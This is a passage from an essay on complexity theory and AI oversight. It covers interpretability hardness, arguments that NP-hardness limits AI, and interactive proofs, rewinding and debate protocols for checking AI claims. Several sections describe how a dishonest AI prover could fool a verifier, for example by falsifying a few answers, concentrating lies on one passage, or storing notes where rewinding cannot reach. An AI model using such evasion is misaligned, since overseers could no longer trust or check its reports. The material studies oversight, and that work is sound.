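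These are also worst-case theorems, so they don't establish whether trained networks are among the hard cases. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on the grounds that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume anything more favourable. They grant that training might produce helpful internal structure, but say that the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods give inconsistent results. That evidence is weak, because the inconsistency could come from poor methods rather than from the hardness of the problem, and a hardness theorem about all networks can't settle which. Developers could also train networks to be easier to interpret, which a theorem about networks in general doesn't rule out. The local queries for circuits, ablation, clamping and patching are NP-complete, so researchers can translate them into satisfiability problems and use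 the solvers that engineers already rely on.

Some researchers have replaced the hard question with one they can answer with a guarantee. A method for finding circuits may return a different circuit when the examples change, even if the prompts are only paraphrased. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a way to certify that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the set of examples. According to the paper, other researchers have certified that a fixed circuit keeps matching the network under small changes to the input. Both guarantees are much narrower than the global queries in the table, but an overseer can obtain them.

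### Do hard problems keep AI weak?

The second family of arguments concerns capability. The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* argues that even superhuman systems will struggle with NP-hard problems, including everyday ones such as scheduling meetings, seating wedding guests and packing a suitcase. If so, people may have less to fear from such systems.

The essayist Gwern Branwen sets out the full argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* before attacking it. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

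1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

If all five premises are true, AI systems will not change much. Gwern accepts that the argument is valid but finds every premise questionable or false.

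The hardness results concern exact solutions to the worst instances, which is a problem for the first premise. Planning problems, for example, are hard in the worst case, but Gwern cites a program that translated one into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that navigates less well than a person follows barcodes on the floor. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold has argued that mathematically hard problems will always leave work for people, but he also mentions that computers already play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Gwern points out that this undermines the argument, because these games are hard in the same sense as the problems that were supposed to stop computers.

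The third premise ignores constant factors, the differences in speed that complexity theorists deliberately leave out. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. In an hour, a person who does one step per second can solve problems up to size 11, and a computer that does a billion steps per second can get to size 41. A thousand such computers would get only to size 51, so extra hardware soon helps very little. But one computer can still solve much larger problems than the person, even though the problem's complexity class is the same for both. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes the related point that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours.

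Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, applied the argument to the design of AI. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, then a system twice as intelligent as its human design team could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of its own level. Gwern objects that the system could get to 100% by copying itself. The model also holds computing power fixed, although a capable system could earn or build more. And improvement doesn't have to continue forever to matter, as long as it stops well above the human level.

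Gwern disputes premises 4 and 5 by arguing that small advantages can add up. The essay compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating of 2882 with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If one treats that as its chance of winning and ignores draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. An investor who earns one percentage point more than others every year benefits in the same way.

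There is some tension between these replies, because if a plan 1% worse than the best is good enough, it is unclear why being 1% better than a rival would matter. Whether a difference that small matters depends on the task. Someone planning a holiday loses almost nothing by taking a slightly worse route, while a shipping company with thin profit margins might win or lose customers over a 1% difference in costs. But even the company doesn't need the perfect solution, only a better one than its competitors have.

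The replies are weakest for cryptography, because cryptographers choose problems that appear hard on typical instances and an attacker gains nothing from an encryption key that is almost right. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow uses "Optiland" for a world in which AI gives people most of the benefits of P = NP while encryption stays secure. Even so, Gwern notes that the mathematics is often the least important factor in a system's security. The US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the mail, tapped cables and exploited software bugs. A capable AI could use some of these methods without solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

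### A delivery route that is slightly too long

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every place on a list. It is NP-hard, but that result applies to lists that grow without limit. The forum post applies it to an afternoon with eight errands. If a map application suggests a route with three hours of driving, the author writes, it is NP-hard to know whether a better one exists. Eight errands can come in only 40,320 orders, and a phone could try them all in well under a second.

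A courier with 100 stops can't try every order, since there are about 10¹⁵⁸ of them. But the courier can find a good route, and can also find out how good it is:

1. Find the shortest set of links that connects the depot and all the stops. This is easy: keep adding the shortest link that joins two places not yet connected to each other. Suppose the total comes to 50 km.
2. Any round trip, with one leg removed, also connects all the places. So the best route must be at least 50 km long.
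3. Driving along every link in both directions visits every stop and returns to the depot, for a total of 100 km. This is already guaranteed to be no more than twice the length of the best route.
4. Skip places already visited, then keep swapping legs of the trip whenever this makes it shorter. Suppose the result is 57 km.

The courier doesn't know the best route, only that it is between 50 and 57 km long. At 30 km an hour, a perfect solution would save at most 14 minutes, and probably much less, because the 50 km lower limit is crude. Researchers with better methods have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is, by Gwern's figures, within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The same percentage of the courier's route would be 27 metres, which will make less difference than traffic.

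### When approximation is hard too

Some problems are also hard to approximate. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version that Lean can check. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. The theorem implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard in the worst case.

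An instance of the unique games problem has variables, each of which takes one of k colours, and rules that link pairs of variables. Under each rule, the colour of one variable determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, finding the colours is easy, because one can choose a colour for one variable, follow the rules from there, and try another colour if they clash. The unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is that the problem becomes very hard once a few rules have to fail, and that with enough colours it is NP-hard even to distinguish instances in which 99% of the rules can hold from instances in which at most 1% can. The conjecture also covers any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

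Before the proof, theorists had worked out many consequences of the conjecture. Suppose a head teacher wants to divide a school's pupils into two groups so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. An algorithm from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. Now that the conjecture is a theorem, we know that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard. An AI system therefore can't do what the courier did and accept a guarantee slightly below perfection. If P ≠ NP, neither the AI nor anyone else has a fast method that guarantees 88% for every pattern of quarrels.

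The 87.8% limit applies to what a fast algorithm can guarantee for every school, and an algorithm may do better on a given school. For a single class of 30 pupils, a computer can try all 537 million divisions. If it is possible to separate every quarrelling pair, we can do so by putting one pupil in the first group, everyone that pupil quarrels with in the second, everyone they quarrel with back in the first, and so on. If a fixed share of all possible pairs quarrel, fast algorithms can get as close to the best division as we like. The theorem implies that hard patterns exist, but it gives no reason to expect one in a school. It also doesn't affect the courier, because fast algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest route between points on a flat map.

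### Is learning to behave like a human intractable?

If AI's advantage over people comes more from learning than from computation, as some researchers think, a proof that learning is intractable would matter more than any hardness result about finding routes. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say it shows that building systems with human-like cognition is intractable, and they conclude that any AI produced in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

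They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟, which pairs situations with the ways people might behave in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves roughly as people do. The requirement is quite weak:

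> Pr[A(s) is a suitable behaviour for situation s] ≥ (the chance that a random behaviour is suitable) + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, and her chance of success can shrink at the same rate.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. An instance consists of a way of drawing examples (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which case holds. Anyone with a fast learning method that always worked could decide this by running it on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program predicted well, the first case would hold, and if repeated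 attempts all failed, the second would. Perfect-vs-Chance is known to be intractable, so no fast learning method can always work.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The reduction gives the learning method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which don't have to resemble human behaviour, so a method could learn well from people and still fail on these examples.

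To show that the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, which they have done for years. It would even show that they can't learn to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

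On Guerzhoy's reading, van Rooij and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn every function that is easy to compute. Learning theorists have known this in outline since the 1980s. Cryptographic functions, for example, are easy to compute but hard to learn, because their designers intend the outputs to look random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, when that problem might have only two variables per clause, which would make it easy.

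Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the task, because Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions, while real engineers have messier data and fewer methods. But they also replaced human behaviour with arbitrary distributions, which may have made the task much harder, so the result may not be a lower bound.

To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough to reduce a hard problem to it, and nobody has such a description. One idea is that people can carry out algorithms, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as the algorithms themselves. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the written steps. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret key, but this is hardly what people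 mean by human-like intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to deal with learning methods that suit the data, just as the networks that learned to classify ImageNet suited photographs.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a fair challenge to the view that human-level intelligence is out of reach for every method. It is less of a challenge to van Rooij and colleagues, whose claim is about learning from examples of behaviour, because evolution didn't produce humans by learning from examples of human behaviour.

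As Guerzhoy says, none of this proves that machine learning will produce human-like minds. But the formal requirement was only to do slightly better than chance, and language models already do far better than that in written conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such evidence that performance can't keep up as situations become more complex. That is a prediction about human behaviour, and a theorem about arbitrary distributions doesn't support it. Even if the prediction were correct, it would offer limited reassurance about danger, since a system can find security holes or prove the Riemann hypothesis without behaving much like a person.

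## Interactive proofs: one AI convincing a limited checker

One bad input is enough to prove that a program has a security hole, but there may be no known short proof that it has none. In that case, an overseer who can only read what an AI system submits cannot verify that the program is secure, though one who can also ask the system questions may be able to.

In an interactive proof, a prover with a great deal of computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with much less questions it over several rounds before accepting or rejecting. The protocol must meet two conditions:

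- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a small probability, however powerful or dishonest it is.

The verifier runs in polynomial time and chooses its questions at random. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript would be an ordinary NP certificate.

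IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, so a verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, including the quantified-formula game. The theorem seems to provide what an overseer needs, because it covers confirming a flaw, ruling out flaws and judging a plan against opponents, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or understand how it works.

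### Counting the solutions of "x or y"

The proof relies largely on a protocol called sum-check, which is easy to follow on the formula "x or y". The prover claims that three of the four ways to assign true or false to x and y make the formula true. The verifier could count these itself, but the same steps also work for a formula with a hundred variables, which has too many assignments to count.

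The protocol first turns the formula into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its values over the four choices of x and y gives the number of choices that make the formula true. Unlike the formula, this expression can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as x = 5, which gives the verifier many more places to check. To keep the numbers small, both parties work modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97.

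1. The prover claims that the count is 3.
2. The prover adds up the expression over both values of y, leaving x open. This gives X when y is 0 and 1 when y is 1, so it sends X + 1.
3. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for X and gets 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim. It then picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5. Since 5 + 1 = 6, it expects the next message to add up to 6.
4. The prover sets x to 5 and leaves y open. It sends 5 + Y − 5Y, or 5 − 4Y.
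5. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for Y and gets 5 + 1 = 6, as expected. It picks another random number, say 7, for which the prover's message gives 5 − 28 = −23, or 74 modulo 97.
6. The verifier works out x + y − xy for itself at the point (5, 7). It gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, which is again 74, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a count of 4. It can't send X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It might send 2X + 1, which passes the test in step 3. But two different straight lines agree in at most one place, even modulo 97, and 2X + 1 agrees with X + 1 only at 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover can tell the truth from then on and won't be caught. If the verifier picks 5, the prover is committed to 11 when the true value is 6, so it has to lie again. It could send 10 − 9Y, which adds up to 11 but agrees with the true line only at 1. When the verifier picks 7, this false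 line gives 44, the expression gives 74, and the verifier rejects.

The prover has a 1 in 97 chance of escaping detection in each round, so the checker accepts a false count with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%. Three independent runs reduce this to about 1 in 114,000, and a larger prime works even better.

The method works because a lie about a single choice of values changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so the verifier doesn't have to know where the lie is. The verifier can check a claim that a formula has no solutions in the same way, although nobody knows a short certificate for such claims in general. To handle every problem in PSPACE, the protocol also translates "there is" and "for every" into arithmetic, with extra steps to keep the polynomials from becoming too complicated.

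### A question that no judge can answer

Only in step 6 does the verifier look at the formula itself. That is where the method breaks down for human judgement.

Suppose a city is considering a housing plan with two optional features. Let x be 1 if the plan caps rents and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 if it allows taller buildings and 0 if it doesn't. An AI system claims that a judge would accept three of the four versions. The protocol runs as before until the verifier has to ask the judge about the plan in which x is 5 and y is 7. The judge can't answer, because there is no such plan.

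The verifier could calculate the missing value from real answers. If J(x, y) is 1 when the judge accepts a version and 0 otherwise, the value at (5, 7) is:

> 24 × J(0, 0) − 30 × J(1, 0) − 28 × J(0, 1) + 35 × J(1, 1)

If the judge rejects only the version with neither feature, this gives −30 − 28 + 35 = −23, as in the example. But the calculation uses all four judgements, and for a plan with 100 optional features it would use 2¹⁰⁰. The verifier also can't let the prover do the calculation, because step 6 is the only step that checks the prover's claims against the judge's judgements.

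Theorists model such a judge as an oracle. A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party is given access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability one relative to a random oracle, whose answer to each possible question is fixed by a separate coin toss.

To see why, take an oracle that says yes or no to each string of 100 bits, and the claim that it says yes to an even number of them. A computer with little memory can check this by asking about every string in turn and keeping a tally. A verifier doesn't have time to do that, and a dishonest prover can fool it:

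1. Suppose the number is really odd. The prover picks one string at random and pretends that the oracle's answer to it is the opposite of what it is. In this pretended world the number is even.
2. The prover then behaves exactly as an honest prover would in the pretended world.
3. An honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier, so this one does too, unless the verifier happens to ask the oracle about the altered string. Even a verifier that asks a million questions has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of doing so.

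Sum-check would have caught this lie by spreading it over many points, but the oracle has no values at those other points.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the inventors of debate, concludes from this that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. We can ask a person questions, but we can't write the person down as a formula and evaluate it at (5, 7). Debate meets this requirement by adding a second AI that argues the other side.

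Irving calls the rule a heuristic and says he has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. He would welcome an application that broke the rule, since techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. He also limits the rule to settings where the judge is something like a person, because other techniques become available when the verifier is a program. Relativising is not enough to make a result useful, because giving everyone the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the AI's intuition.

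One could try to get around the rule by training a neural network to imitate the judge. IP = PSPACE applies to the network because it is an ordinary calculation. But the AI would then be proving that the network approves of the plan, which answers the original question only if the network agrees with the judge on the plans the AI proposes.

### How many judgements a checker needs

A verifier that has to consult people should do so as rarely as possible, but *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that in general it can't save much. For any number of steps t, there are computations with access to a random oracle that take t steps, but that no protocol lets a verifier check with a number of oracle questions that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the protocol has several rounds and only needs to be secure against provers with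 limited computing power. If human judgements play the role of the oracle, checking a conclusion may therefore take a number of judgements proportional to the number needed to reach it.

The theorem depends on the oracle being random, so that one answer gives no hint about any other. But a lawyer who approves a clause in one contract will probably approve it in the next. The result rules out protocols that work for every possible oracle. A protocol could still exploit regularity in the judgements or tolerance in the task.

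*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols with a single prover, because debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which argues for the truth. The prover in Shamir's theorem may need exponential time, which no real AI system has. In these protocols the honest prover takes polynomial time and the verifier takes much less.

Their first setting is a robust computation. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when someone changes up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. In the second setting the computation can be fragile, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree. These are the costs to the verifier, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

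| Setting | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's computing time | Rounds | Secure against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust; no question depends on an earlier answer | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D | Any prover |
| Robust; questions may depend on earlier answers | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | Any prover |
| Robust, using cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle, using cryptography | 1 | n | Constant | Polynomial-time provers |

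Here n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of oracle answers the whole computation uses, and D is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. The oracle questions fall into d levels, and the questions in each level may depend on answers from earlier levels. In the first two protocols, the prover gets a false claim accepted with probability at most 2^(−σ).

The number of questions in the robust protocols does not depend on ℓ. Suppose an AI sorts 100,000 complaints by predicting how a human reviewer would answer a question about each one, and it falsifies 1% of the answers. A checker who puts 300 randomly chosen questions to the reviewer has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every false answer. 300 questions would also be enough for 100 million complaints if the AI falsified 1% of those answers. But if it falsified only one answer out of 100,000, the checker would find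 it 0.3% of the time, which is why the conclusion must not depend on any single answer.

Spot checks aren't enough by themselves, because the AI might show the checker one set of answers and base its conclusion on another. The third protocol in the table prevents this:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and records every question to the judge with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. It can't alter an entry afterwards without being caught, unless it can break the cryptography.
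3. It proves, using a standard protocol for problems in NP, that it has a record with this fingerprint and that the recorded answers lead to the claimed conclusion.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the AI to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the judge. It rejects if any answer differs.

This saves human effort only if the AI can predict the judge's answers without asking, and the protocol requires very accurate predictions. If the computation is 1%-robust, the verifier checks 200 entries. An honest AI that predicts the judge's answers correctly 99% of the time passes all 200 checks only about 13% of the time, even though its conclusion may well be right. A practical version would have to allow a few mismatches.

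### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when people are the oracle, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being right wouldn't mean much. When a task is not robust, they suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Their own example of a long legal contract shows that this doesn't always work. The contract is acceptable only if a human expert would approve every passage, so one bad passage changes the verdict. Suppose 11 experts read each of its 1,000 passages, giving 11,000 answers. Changing six answers about the same passage is enough to reverse the outcome. The computation tolerates any five changes, so ε is 5/11,000 and the verifier has to check 4,400 entries. Having one expert read the whole contract would take only 1,000 checks. Asking several experts protects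 against random mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers on one passage.

Robustness therefore suits questions about averages and clear majorities, such as whether most of an AI system's answers to customers are polite. But an overseer worried about a rare disaster is usually asking a question it doesn't suit, such as whether a program has any backdoor. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

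In the low-degree protocol, the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question because the protocol restores the spreading of errors. The prover encodes all its questions to the oracle in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and commits to both. The verifier picks a random point, obtains the value of each polynomial there, and asks the oracle whether the second value is the correct answer to the first. If even one of the prover's answers were false, this check would fail at almost every point.

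But the question at a random point is again of the (5, 7) kind. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle can answer it, though a person can't. A database could, because there is a standard way to extend any table of 0s and 1s to a polynomial. However, the value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the table, so someone the verifier trusts would have to process the whole database to supply it.

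Both settings also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation but lacks the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues name the case where nobody has such a description as an open problem. The shopper who can't say what makes a refrigerator best for her is in this situation, and more efficient protocols won't supply the missing description.

### Restoring the AI from a saved copy

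A developer can save an AI system's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, which the system answers with no memory of the first. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique in place of cryptography.

In this protocol, the AI prepares a long proof but does not send it. The verifier asks for the symbol at one position, restores the AI to its state just after finishing the proof, and asks for the symbol at another. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question. The replies therefore behave like entries in an already printed document, and the AI can't adjust one lie to fit another.

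The method still requires a robust computation. For an output of m bits, the verifier runs in time about n + m + 1/ε and makes about 1/ε oracle queries. It must also read the description of the computation once beforehand, but it can reuse that work for other inputs. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation. One run accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, and repeated runs can make this probability arbitrarily small.

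Because the protocol uses no cryptography, its guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this more prudent now that AI systems are testing the assumptions behind cryptography. They cite AI results against the exponential time hypothesis, and an algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm that works only if those results hold. Many encryption systems rely on this logarithm being hard to compute.

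The protocol was tested on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a weak classifier that saw only six pixels of an image at a time and named the right digit for 59.4% of random selections. The computation ran the classifier on many such selections from one image and checked whether a majority of its answers were, for example, "5". As the number of selections rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the verifier took 12% as long as running the computation directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long. The risk of accepting a false claim was about one in a trillion.

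This experiment shows that the protocol runs and that the resources it uses grow as the theory predicts, but the task did not need a prover. Guan and colleagues note that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many selections itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and this one did neither. Guan and colleagues also picked 50 images for which the computation was robust, and they did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a large model means copying its state every time.

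The guarantee fails completely if a dishonest prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An agent that can write to a shared disk or send messages could leave itself a record of earlier questions, so the verifier would have to isolate it during questioning. The verifier also has to control the machine that runs the model, which is possible for a developer checking its own model but not for a customer who reaches it over the internet.

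Another option is for the oracle to digitally sign each answer, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) assumes. The AI can then prove that it used genuine answers, without a second AI and even if the computation is fragile. This works well for a laboratory that signs its test results. It saves less work when the oracle is a person, because the AI can't forge signatures and so has to get every answer from that person instead of predicting it.

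### When a person carries out the checks

All these protocols treat the judge's answers as correct by definition and have a flawless algorithm do the checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead makes the person the verifier. The claim is true or false regardless of what the person thinks, and the person may make mistakes in checking it.

In one protocol, a user questions a language model about a fixed claim. Each passed check counts as evidence for the claim. The user accepts the claim once there is enough evidence, but rejects it as soon as one check fails. If the user knows upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often they carry out a check incorrectly, they can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a level chosen in advance, whatever the model does. However, a true claim must also pass every check,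 and its chance of doing so is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probabilities that the model answers adequately and the user checks correctly.

One of their examples is an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by comparing randomly chosen requirements with her records. Suppose there are 50 requirements and the schedule violates one. Each random check misses the conflict 98% of the time, so she needs about 150 checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%. If she wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of her checks, she will accept a perfect schedule only 22% of the time. She would do better to go through all 50 requirements once.

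Random checks work much better when the task has some algebra in it. To test whether a table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B, a checker can choose a random column of 0s and 1s, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and it catches a wrong product at least half the time, wherever the error is. The chance that five such checks all miss a wrong product is at most 1 in 32. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with the same effort, a person could meet their standard by doing five of these checks but not by doing the full multiplication. But they assumed the figures for mental effort, and their experiments included no people.

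### When the checker is a program

If the verifier is a program and the task has a mathematical definition, there is no judge to consult and relativisation is not a concern. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models for this case in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct.

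Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to prove its answers about greatest common divisors to a verifier. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It can prove this by supplying the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

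The guarantee has two parts. The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every prover: it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even from a model that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works. The model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average. A model is β-self-proving if

> Pr[the verifier accepts the model's answer to x] ≥ β

when x comes from some specified distribution of questions. Such a model is correct with probability at least β − s on that distribution. More usefully, someone with a single question doesn't have to rely on the average. If the model can't prove its answer to that question, they learn not to use it. A model that behaves badly on unusual inputs can refuse to help or waste the user's time, but it can hardly ever get a false answer accepted.

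Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such models. In the first, the model imitates transcripts of conversations that the verifier accepted. In the second, it holds conversations with the verifier, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method. But the reward in such training often comes from an answer key or a set of software tests. An answer key doesn't cover new questions, and a program can pass every test and still be wrong, so users of a model trained this way don't necessarily get a sound verifier.

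The theory applies to any task that has an interactive proof, which by Shamir's theorem includes every decision problem in PSPACE. In practice, someone has to write the verifier and prove it sound, and the model has to learn to produce the proofs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) calls the reliance on hand-written verifiers a limitation of this work and studies trained verifiers. A trained verifier could handle tasks that nobody can write a checking program for, but its developers would no longer have a proof that a determined prover can't fool it.

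## Debate between two AIs as a PSPACE computation

The sum-check protocol breaks down with a human judge because its last step may ask about a plan that can't exist. Debate avoids such questions by adding a second AI, which gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these rules:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer.
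2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The game is zero-sum, so one can win only if the other loses.

Developers would train the systems by having them play this game many times. A trained system can then answer without a debate. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard that as an empirical question for each kind of debate, but one can prove it for some mathematical questions.

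### Counting primes by halves

Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. There are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says 7. She has to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. She then splits the count for that half in the same way.

| Round | Alice's claims | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
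| 2 | 1 prime from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 1 prime from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The judge had to check four additions and whether one number was prime, but did not have to count the primes.

Putting the extra prime somewhere else wouldn't have helped Alice. Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so in every round the count for at least one half is false, and Bob can pick that half. If she had answered 6, she could have given true counts throughout, and Bob would have lost whichever halves he picked.

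In a debate over the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, Bob makes only 1,000 picks, while the fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues mention would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. The same method works for any long deterministic calculation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through and at the end, Bob picks the half of the run that contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

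### The theorem and its proof

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H such that a debate with polynomially many moves, played optimally, gives the right answer. The proof uses the quantified-formula game:

1. Every PSPACE problem translates into that game, so the answer for an instance q is yes exactly when a statement of this form is true:

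> There is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that ... H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, ..., xₙ) = 1

2. Alice argues for yes and chooses the values that follow "there is". Bob argues for no and chooses the values that follow "for every".
3. The judge computes H from the question and the chosen values. Alice wins if the result is 1.
4. If the statement is true, Alice always has a choice that keeps it true, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps it false. The side with the right answer therefore wins if it plays optimally.

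The three-variable formula from the beginning, (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), gives a three-move debate. The quantified statement is false, and Bob wins by giving y the same value as x.

The translation in step 1 is itself a debate, in which each round halves the part of a computer's run that is in dispute. If 1,000 bits describe the computer's complete state, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. A run that stops never repeats a state, so it takes fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. In each round, Alice names the state halfway through ("there is a midpoint") and Bob picks a half to dispute next ("for every half"). After about 1,000 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

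Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can play through all the possible debates one at a time and work out who wins. Complexity theorists knew this long before debate was proposed as a way to train AI systems. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits the result to Chandra and Stockmeyer (1976) and Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981).

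The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments, although the answer depends on the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether an expert's opening move is good, but can watch two experts continue the game and count the score at the end. The result is evidence about the opening move only if both experts play well.

### From direct answers to long debates

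Shorter debates reach smaller classes. Irving and colleagues pair each class with a way of training AI systems:

| Moves | Form of the question | Class | Corresponding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | A person supplies answers and the AI learns to reproduce them |
| 1 | There is an x such that H(q, x) | NP | The AI proposes an answer and a person scores it |
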